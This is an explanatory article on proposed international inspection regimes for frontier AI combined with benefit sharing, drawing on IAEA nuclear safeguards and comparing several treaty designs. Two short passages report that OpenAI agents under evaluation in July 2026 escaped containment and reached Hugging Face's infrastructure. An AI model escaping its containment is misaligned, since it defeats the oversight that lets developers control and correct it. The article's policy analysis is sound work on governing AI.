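# International verification of advanced AI combined with benefit sharing

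## What the proposed regime is and the terms it uses

International verification of advanced AI combined with benefit sharing is a proposed arrangement between states. A member state accepts limits on the most capable AI systems built on its territory and lets outside inspectors check its compliance. In return, the inspectors tell it whether other members are complying, and it receives a share of the technology's benefits, which might be use of the leading systems, computing power, training for its engineers, or cash. No such regime exists, but its supporters model it on nuclear energy, where states accept inspection and receive help with power, medicine and farming.

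The proposals use different names for the inspecting body, and "AI agency" is the generic term for any of them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system can drop out of the category when better ones arrive. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits by providing resources, access to systems, or money.

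### Why inspection and sharing come as a pair

Most countries have no company at the frontier of AI. A treaty that caps the training of very large models has little effect on these countries this year, but it removes their option to train such models later and may keep the few current leaders in place. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in November 2026 that five companies own more than 70% of global AI computing capacity (The Straits Times, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*).

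Under the proposed regime, states receive a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting limits on their own AI development. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, a plan for the United States and its allies, describes sharing as compensation for the burdens of regulation. He wants it to be generous, partly because some in the Global South feel that nuclear assistance fell short of its promises. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to chips the main inducement. Only states whose regulation had been certified by the international agency could import the most advanced AI chips. This is as much a threat as a reward, and governments without certification would probably see it that way.

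Benefit sharing also depends on verification. A supplier that ships chips abroad or hands over a trained model can no longer see what happens to them. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could take the assets, leave the agreement and keep them. Inspection gives the supplier some chance of noticing a problem while it can still withhold the next delivery. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says more generally that trusted and confidential ways of checking claims about frontier AI could ease international tension and help spread the benefits.

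In return for accepting verification, the United States and China might each want assurance about the other's secret projects. Neither would sign for subsidised access to the other's chatbots. Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued in July 2026 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was created because Washington and Moscow were each willing to be observed in order to observe the other. If he is right, benefits large enough to attract fifty smaller states might do nothing to attract the two countries with most of the frontier developers.

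Verification and benefit sharing can also exist separately. American and Soviet arms treaties provided for on-site inspection without sharing, and aid programmes routinely transfer technology without inspections. O'Keefe thinks his plan may have to compete with Chinese offers of technology on easier terms, which would give governments that dislike inspections an alternative. No state has yet accepted limits on AI in exchange for benefits, so the claim that sharing will win states' consent rests for now on argument and the nuclear precedent.

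### Atoms for Peace and the dual mandate

That precedent begins with a US president's address to the UN General Assembly, *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953). Eisenhower said that the American nuclear monopoly had ended and that other states, possibly all of them, would eventually have the knowledge too. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and electricity for regions short of power. He recommended the plan partly because it could start without the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would provoke, which makes the speech a slightly awkward model for a regime meant to combine sharing with inspection.

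The body that followed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), combined the two. Its Statute entered into force in 1957. Article II requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and, as far as it can, to keep its assistance out of military use. This is a dual mandate, in which one body both promotes a technology's peaceful use and guards against its misuse. The agency calls its measures against misuse safeguards. At first, these covered only help that passed through the agency, unless the states concerned asked it to cover other nuclear activity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept broader safeguards.

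States still make this bargain and argue over its terms. *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, a November 2026 Reuters report in the Times of Israel, describes a planned deal on civil nuclear cooperation between the United States and Saudi Arabia, which US lawmakers had yet to approve. Inspectors could enter any place on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. They could not make snap visits to undeclared sites, and non-proliferation experts object that the deal leaves Saudi Arabia free to enrich uranium. A supplier that wants a deal for its own reasons may accept weaker inspection, and an AI version of the bargain would carry the same risk. Recipients complain that inspection gets too much weight. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026), which is not a neutral party, protested that safeguards take most of the agency's regular budget and leave technical help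 dependent on extra contributions.

### How developers make frontier AI

Inspectors of AI would mostly examine hardware. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, which are large buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. Compute is the computing power that the chips supply.

A developer uses compute for training and inference. In training, it feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Belfield notes that training the most capable systems takes months and uses a large fraction of a company's computing power. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Developers also run inference before they release a product. In July 2026,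 OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists this among several incidents that all happened during testing, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered them.

The size of a training run has a unit. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a run is roughly:

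number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running

The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 30,000 chips for a little over three months, or 3,000 chips for more than two and a half years. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore work out the largest run it could finish in a given time. The count does not show whether the chips were used for that run or to answer customers' questions, which is harder to find out and requires separate checks.

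Governments have already written rules that use FLOP. Belfield explains that 10²⁶ FLOP became a standard threshold for extra scrutiny because a developer can state a training run's compute in advance, whereas people often learn what a system can do only after training or even after release. FLOP is an imperfect proxy for danger because better methods can produce more capable systems with the same number of operations.

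The totals have climbed steeply. Belfield puts GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4, of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. He thinks another jump of the same size is possible by 2030, in a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. (An H100-equivalent expresses a stock of mixed chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. It does not measure electricity: twenty million actual H100s, at about 700 watts each, would draw 14 gigawatts, so the projection must assume more efficient chips.)

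Hardware on this scale is hard to hide, and inspectors can count the chips, buildings and power lines. Few firms can make this hardware. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states. He expects regulators could focus on five to ten developers. His case depends on frontier training staying large and concentrated, and he concedes that it would weaken if extra compute stopped improving models, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites.

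A model's weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Once a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", nobody can take them back. The same is true of stolen weights, and of training methods once people know them. A provider that keeps the weights and sells only the model's answers can cut a customer off. That makes access a revocable benefit, meaning one the provider can stop supplying if the recipient breaks the rules. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The power to cut off access will reassure suppliers, but it would worry a country whose hospitals' software was built on those models.

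The comparison with uranium is weakest here, because enriched uranium can't be duplicated by copying a file. O'Keefe adds that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so an agency that restricts them interferes with ordinary activity much more.

### Setting standards, verifying compliance, enforcing it

People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" may want it to do any of three jobs. Setting standards means writing down what developers or states must do. Verification means finding out whether they did it. Enforcement means penalizing or stopping those that did not.

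The IAEA Statute keeps these jobs in separate provisions. One lets the agency adopt safety standards, and another lets it run safeguards. The agency has limited means of enforcement, such as suspending a member's privileges, and it must notify the UN Security Council of matters within the Council's competence. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action, so even perfect inspections may lead to no enforcement.

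O'Keefe divides the work similarly for AI. A central organisation would publish standards, and members would write them into their own law. The organisation's experts and other members would then check compliance, and a state that did not comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, divides the work further, treating standardisation, auditing, verification, incentives and scientific consensus-building as separate processes.

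Standards are the easiest of these to produce, and news readers can mistake them for the others. Biometric Update reports that the security study group of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year. Such standards can define how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but not who has to comply, who inspects, or what penalty follows a violation.

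### The position in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no international body had the power to inspect AI developers. Accascina wrote in July that no multilateral organisation had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and that no arrangement existed for evaluating training runs. British and American government institutes test frontier models, but under voluntary agreements with the companies. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, but only for the EU market.

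None of the year's diplomacy had changed this. The UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue exist to assess evidence and build agreement, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agenda reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* covers testing practices and a channel for incident alerts but does not mention inspection. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to create a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN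 chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

### The order of the decisions

The nuclear record comes before any design work, as the longest trial of the exchange that anyone has run. After that the decisions fall into a rough order, because each one narrows the next: inspectors can check only what members have agreed to open, and an agency can withdraw only what it still controls. Negotiators are unlikely to respect the sequence. O'Keefe, for one, wants the states that would receive benefits to help shape the whole package from the beginning. But the logic runs as follows:

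1. What kind of body to create, and whether one agency should carry both duties.
2. Where it gets its legal authority, its members and its money.
3. What members must declare, and what inspectors may examine.
4. How inspectors count chips and look for sites that nobody declared.
5. How they establish what the declared computers did.
6. How they examine a site or a model without carrying off its secrets.
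7. Which benefits members receive and on what conditions, including where a benefit makes monitoring harder.
8. Who judges a suspected violation, and what happens to the violator.

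## How nuclear safeguards and peaceful-use programmes work

### From owning plants to inspecting them

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a US government committee produced in 1946, was the first American proposal for controlling nuclear energy. It recommended that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, rather than only inspect plants run by national governments. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material and inspectors would have to judge which it was making. Under the proposal, only the authority could run such plants, so finding a national one would be enough to establish a violation.

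Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the scheme was fully working. The Soviet Union refused, and Washington rejected a Soviet counter-proposal to ban all nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Their explanations for the plan's failure include Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is in the review, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals are unlikely to see an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

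The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a smaller undertaking in which states kept their plants and the agency checked some of them. Eisenhower had proposed that it also store and distribute uranium, but it did little of this because the US Congress preferred to supply partners directly under bilateral deals. Governments that supply AI would face the same temptation, since distributing a valuable good directly lets them keep the leverage.

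The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it where they can. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarming.

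Some of these promises are firmer than others. Article III is backed by inspectors and reports, but Article IV names no sum of money, and Article VI has no deadline and no one to check progress. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If they are right, the two rivals did not join because of civilian help.

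### A safeguards cycle, step by step

A cycle starts with a declaration. The government sends the agency design information on each nuclear plant, including its layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, and the material's route through the building. For a new plant, the first details are due as soon as the government decides to build. The government then reports its stock of material and any later changes to it. The agency uses the design information to work out how someone could remove material and where to take measurements to detect it.

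Accounting is the central measure. The operator takes stock at intervals, and the agency checks whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, so the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids it almost never is, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg even if nothing was stolen, and a theft within that margin could go undetected. The IAEA also has to limit false alarms, since staff must investigate each one. According to its 2001 glossary, its statistical tests usually allow a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

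Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. After counting the material in a store, an inspector can attach a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier count is still valid. Cameras monitor material that has to move, for example from above a spent fuel pond. When a seal or camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

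During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count items, check the seals, review the footage and take samples. They also plan for the possibility that a state is cheating. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists concealment methods such as forged records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material that a state borrows from another plant while the inspectors are present.

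Once a year, the agency combines the results with other information, such as trade data and news reports, and draws a conclusion about each state. The scope of the conclusion depends on how much access the state has granted.

### How much material, and how soon

The inspection schedule depends on two numbers, the significant quantity and the timeliness goal. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. A timeliness goal is how quickly the agency aims to detect the sudden removal of that amount. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition.

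| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

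The 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235 in the material, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so uranium enriched to 60% reaches the limit at about 42 kg.

The timeliness goal sets the interval between checks, and the significant quantity sets what a check must be able to detect. A store with 40 kg of separated plutonium holds five significant quantities and would need a check about every month. A pond with the same amount of plutonium in spent fuel would need one about every three months. The one-month goal is still in use. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records a letter reminding Iran of it. The goal is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal, so a state that diverted metal just after a visit could finish weapon components before the next one.

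The significant quantity also determines how much work each visit involves. If a store holds 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, a government has to empty eight of them to obtain 8 kg. An inspector who tests 50 cans at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those eight. In the agency's 2001 glossary, 90% is the "high" detection level and 20% is the "low" level, for which testing six cans is enough.

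If the threshold were 4 kg, the inspector would have to test 87 cans to keep the 90% chance. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, though for its own purposes and with different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure. He adds that changing the number is politically charged among IAEA members because the agency is short of money. The threshold negotiators set for AI would also determine the inspection budget.

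### How the inspectors' powers grew

Early safeguards agreements covered only the items they listed. Under the type known as INFCIRC/66, named after the 1965 IAEA circular that set it out, a state could place one imported reactor and its fuel under safeguards and leave a neighbouring reactor out. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still have agreements of this kind.

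The treaty needed wider safeguards, so the model agreement of the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. In practice, inspectors mostly went to agreed points in declared plants and checked the declared figures. They could tell whether those figures were correct, but they had few ways to tell whether the state had declared all its material.

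The weakness became obvious in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the agency had been inspecting declared material for years.

In 1993 the agency began a programme of reform and separated the proposals it could adopt at once under its existing legal authority from those that needed new consent from states. The first group included taking swabs for traces of nuclear material in places inspectors could already enter. The second became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on a wider range of activities, including research and equipment exports, and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. States can decline it. By the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force, according to El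 Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the agency's annual statement.

The agency's conclusions reflect these layers of consent. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, with more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites, and reported as follows:

| Agreement in force | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
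| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement on listed items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The listed items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material at selected sites remained in peaceful activities, or the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allows |
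| Outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | None |

El Balad reports that the agency drew conclusions on 179 states for 2025. That was 28 years after it adopted the protocol, but the number of states where it could give full assurance that there was no secret nuclear material was still 75.

The entry for the five nuclear-weapon states is the most relevant to AI. These states choose which sites to offer for safeguards and may later withdraw material from them. They include the United States and China, where an AI agency would do most of its work. The IAEA has decades of experience inspecting states that gave up nuclear weapons, but much less inspecting states that kept them. The American and Soviet arms treaties are probably a better precedent for inspecting those states.

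### What members receive

The IAEA shares the benefits of nuclear technology mainly through its technical cooperation programme. Governments propose projects in two-year cycles, and the agency supplies experts, training and equipment. Much of this work has little to do with power stations. For example, the IAEA (2025) mentions mammography units for Latin America, support for training 80 radiation medicine professionals in a year, and a food programme with 23 participating countries.

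Members must pay towards the regular budget, which funds safeguards, but payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary, with a target for the total. For the 2026–27 cycle, AllMind, a news-summary service, reports 452 proposed projects and payments to the fund of €70.6 million by the end of October 2025. That was 72.1% of the target, which implies a target of about €98 million. The programme serves roughly 150 countries, so the fund averages well under €1 million per country. Funding for inspectors is not secure either. AllMind puts overdue compulsory contributions at about €135 million, enough to threaten the payroll.

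*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the IAEA's peaceful-use programme as giving states access in exchange for good standing and compliance with safeguards. In practice the link is looser, because the programme is open to IAEA members outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Pakistan, which has long taken part. Researchers dispute whether civilian nuclear help has made weapons easier to build.

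The agency's uranium bank in Kazakhstan has stricter conditions. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fuel one large power reactor, for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it for at least 20 years. A country using the bank must pay the market price and show that it cannot buy the fuel elsewhere. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The agency must have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and its Board of Governors must have no open safeguards dispute about the country.

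Supporters hoped that a guaranteed fuel supply would give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make bomb material. Many developing countries thought such schemes served the commercial or strategic interests of the nuclear powers, and they feared depending on a few suppliers and losing their right to enrich. Suppliers had withdrawn before. After Iran's revolution in 1979, Germany stopped work on the Bushehr reactor and the United States cut off fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The US directive that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026 would give AI customers a similar reason to want a reserve outside any one government's control.

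### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the whole comparison between nuclear and AI governance. They credit the IAEA with extraordinary success, except in Iraq, but attribute it to physics. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, and those materials leave traces that inspectors can measure. They describe AI as essentially software with uses everywhere, which makes it difficult or impossible to contain. They would prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration to approve products, and an international body like the UN's climate panel to gather evidence.

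The supply of AI chips may be easier to control than the supply of nuclear items. Belfield finds that many steps of the chip supply chain have fewer companies than make any item on the nuclear suppliers' list, and he uses this to answer the claim that AI is uncontrollable software. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, but they don't consider whether inspectors could use that fact.

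Nuclear work is easier to detect than AI work. A swab can pick up a few particles of uranium long after the work has stopped. A chip leaves no comparable trace, although a large data centre is hard to hide. Hatz cites a 2023 paper in which Baker argues that verifying AI rules could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if the rules focus on hardware and researchers develop the methods in advance. This forecast depends on work that nobody has finished.

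Copying remains the weakest point of the analogy. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but a country with the blueprints still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Hatz notes that published weights could undermine controls that rely on hardware. Belfield's focus on chips lets inspectors see training, and perhaps very large deployments, but not a copied file.

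O'Keefe notes that AI chips have a wide range of civilian uses, which also weakens the comparison with nuclear technology. A regime limited to the largest training runs would avoid most ordinary users of these chips, but it could stay that narrow only while larger training runs produce the more dangerous models.

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to verifying AI than critics suggest. Unlike the early nuclear programmes, which states ran, most frontier AI is run by companies, but private firms also own many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects. The treaty binds the government, which requires the companies by law to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. An AI treaty could work the same way if governments were willing to pass the laws over the companies' objections.

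The last difference is speed. The Additional Protocol came 40 years after the founding of the IAEA, while training compute grew ten-thousandfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The timing of nuclear inspections also relies on a delay that may not exist for AI. Diverted plutonium needs days or weeks of work before it becomes a bomb component, whereas a stolen model can run as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips. Monthly inspections would therefore do little against the theft of model weights, although they might catch a training run that lasts for months.

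Critics also point to disagreement about the danger. Afina and Lewis wrote in mid-2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of existential risk from AI and that such fears distracted from present harms. The containment failure at OpenAI in July 2026 makes loss of control harder to call hypothetical, but it is not evidence that AI could cause human extinction. No AI event has alarmed every government as Hiroshima did.

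Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the analogy, because many researchers don't use it as a template. They take from it a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, warnings about what failed, and proof that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously. These are good reasons to study the nuclear record, but they don't help much in judging whether an inspectorate for AI would work.

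### Which safeguards tools carry over

Krawec sets the general dispute aside and reviews 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states. For each tool, she looks for an equivalent in model development and in compute, and assesses how difficult it would be to implement technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. She examines three of the tools in detail.

She rates the IAEA's open-source database as highly feasible to copy. The agency's software collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. An independent group could build a similar database for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without needing anyone's permission.

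Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, such as details of their uranium ore concentrate exports, or report more than once a year. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add incident reports and audit results. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them.

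Krawec gives a low rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a facility. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. She finds the idea sound, but her main objection is that no organisation has the power to demand such a list.

These ratings pose a problem for anyone designing a regime, because the tool outsiders could start using soonest relies on what developers and governments make public, and the tool closest to nuclear accounting has to wait for a treaty. But a low rating due to the lack of an agency is not an argument against creating one. A list of computer hardware is also probably easier to compile than an account of plutonium in solution. Krawec leaves technical cooperation, the sharing half of the bargain, to later research.

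## Comparing the main designs for an AI agency

Krawec found that no organisation has the power to demand a list of the chips in a data centre. Several groups have proposed bodies that would have that power or try to manage without it. Some of these groups want the body to keep frontier AI safe while companies continue developing it, and others want it to make the companies stop. They also disagree about whether China should be a founder, a later member or the country the others guard against. Five designs cover most of this range. They differ in what they limit, who joins, who inspects, what members share and what stops a member from leaving.

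### A club that controls the chips

Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, members commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and keeping high-risk systems away from non-members. He intends these commitments to support one another. For example, the controls on outsiders are meant to stop a country from undercutting the rest with looser rules.

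The rules would apply only to frontier AI models with specific dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers would test their models for these abilities, and each country could regulate models without them as it liked.

The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the club, because they control the supply of AI chips. O'Keefe puts their share of the supply chain's value at more than 90%. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features. O'Keefe expects the club to start like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls. The club could later control cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. Most states that followed the rules could join, though he leaves open whether that includes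 non-democracies.

Besides checks by the central organisation's experts and by other members, O'Keefe expects the most powerful members to use their intelligence services, police and diplomats to find and correct lapses, a check that treaties seldom spell out.

Belfield proposes two institutions. His International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, a dual mandate he copies from the IAEA. A treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would penalise states that the agency had not certified by denying them advanced chips. He argues that this would not affect most of the computer industry, because such chips are under 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. He also thinks the penalty would work fairly quickly, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, so a country could not protect itself by stockpiling.

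The agency would grow in five stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test the leading models.
2. The institutes share data, exchange staff and run joint tests through their existing network.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to turn the institutes' methods into common safeguards.
4. The agency starts to check whether companies keep their promises, by comparing what they publish with national rules and independent test results. It also tries out remote monitoring.
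5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

Because the early stages need little new authority, governments could easily start them and just as easily stop them. British and American cooperation has already proved fragile. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving Britain's institute early access to their models and lifted the block only that month. If the United States will cut off Britain, other members can't count on shared testing. The agency would also have no inspectors of its own in data centres until the last stage, so for years it would rely on what companies chose to publish.

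The Secure Chips Agreement would develop alongside the agency. Members would first register each advanced chip, then add custody records and random audits, then require security features in the chips. They would refuse chips to states outside the agency only after taking these steps.

Belfield expects the agency to exclude China, at least at first, because of hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He accepts that a chip treaty would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that it would look unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. He replies that export controls already deny China the best chips, whereas his treaty would offer a way to regain access to them. But a state would have to take part in the agency to qualify, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast that China will be excluded.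 The treaty offers more to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could pass the agency's checks, though he expects them to resent the new conditions.

The threat of losing chips is also a poor way to keep the United States in the agreement, since American companies design most of them. Allies have some leverage because Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms carry out essential steps in chip production. Belfield considers whether these allies could build a rival AI project without the United States, but he doubts it because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection. An American government that tired of the rules could probably leave and keep its chips. The United States has also not yet accepted the first of O'Keefe's commitments. Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but CNA reports that it is voluntary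 and has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Belfield would eventually add a joint development project in which the allies pool money and buy the newest chips. Members could use its models through a central service, or licensed organisations could run copies under the agency's supervision. The United States would probably make the decisions, and its allies would have a right to be consulted but no formal vote. Belfield leaves the question of what poorer countries could bargain for to later research.

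### Certifying countries instead of laboratories

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would assess governments, which would oversee the laboratories themselves. States would agree on standards for overseeing civilian AI, and the organisation would certify a whole country if its oversight met them. Certified countries could enforce the standards by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.

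*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to earn a certificate. A member that continued this trade could lose its own certificate, so every member would have a reason to enforce the restrictions.

Civil aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and other governments can consider the results when deciding whether to let those airlines land. Belfield also compares the proposal by Trager and colleagues to the bodies that govern shipping and combat money laundering. He says it differs from the agency he proposes only in degree. If a company hid a large training run, his inspectors might find it by visiting the data centre, while the organisation Trager and colleagues propose would be more likely to check whether the national regulator had the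 powers and staff to find it.

Governments would give up less under this design. Foreign inspectors would have little need to enter a laboratory, so trade secrets would stay with national authorities, and the international staff could be small. But everyone would depend on the honesty of those authorities. A government that wanted its leading company to win could pass good laws and enforce them weakly. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a certificate would provide no information about a military programme.

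The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can identify an aircraft's airline from its registration, but can't tell by looking at a car part whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. AI is now part of so much ordinary work that members would have to require paperwork for almost all imports or make the ban much narrower. A ban on AI services looks easier to enforce because customers buy them directly from a known provider.

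Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a more gradual version. A new body would bring national safety authorities together and make sure each state adopts minimum rules, such as model registration. Conditions on market access would come later.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most restrictive design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would keep the ban until researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They think this could take decades.

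Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and a hundredth of the threshold for extra scrutiny in the rules he builds on. Medium-sized runs would need permission. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site, and either could refuse.

Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would make a cap on hardware alone ineffective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a run below 10²² would need no permission. A sudden advance could shorten that time. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold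 on its own. They propose restricting research even though they call it controversial and normally a bad idea.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. Other countries would join the treaty but have no vote on the council unless the two founders admitted them to it. Every positive decision would need both founders' consent, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Both would also continue to spy on each other's AI projects. The arrangement would give them the mutual observation that Accascina thought the superpowers wanted from the IAEA.

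Scher and colleagues want almost every country to join, because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. Taiwan is an awkward case because China would be a founder, yet Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. They point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

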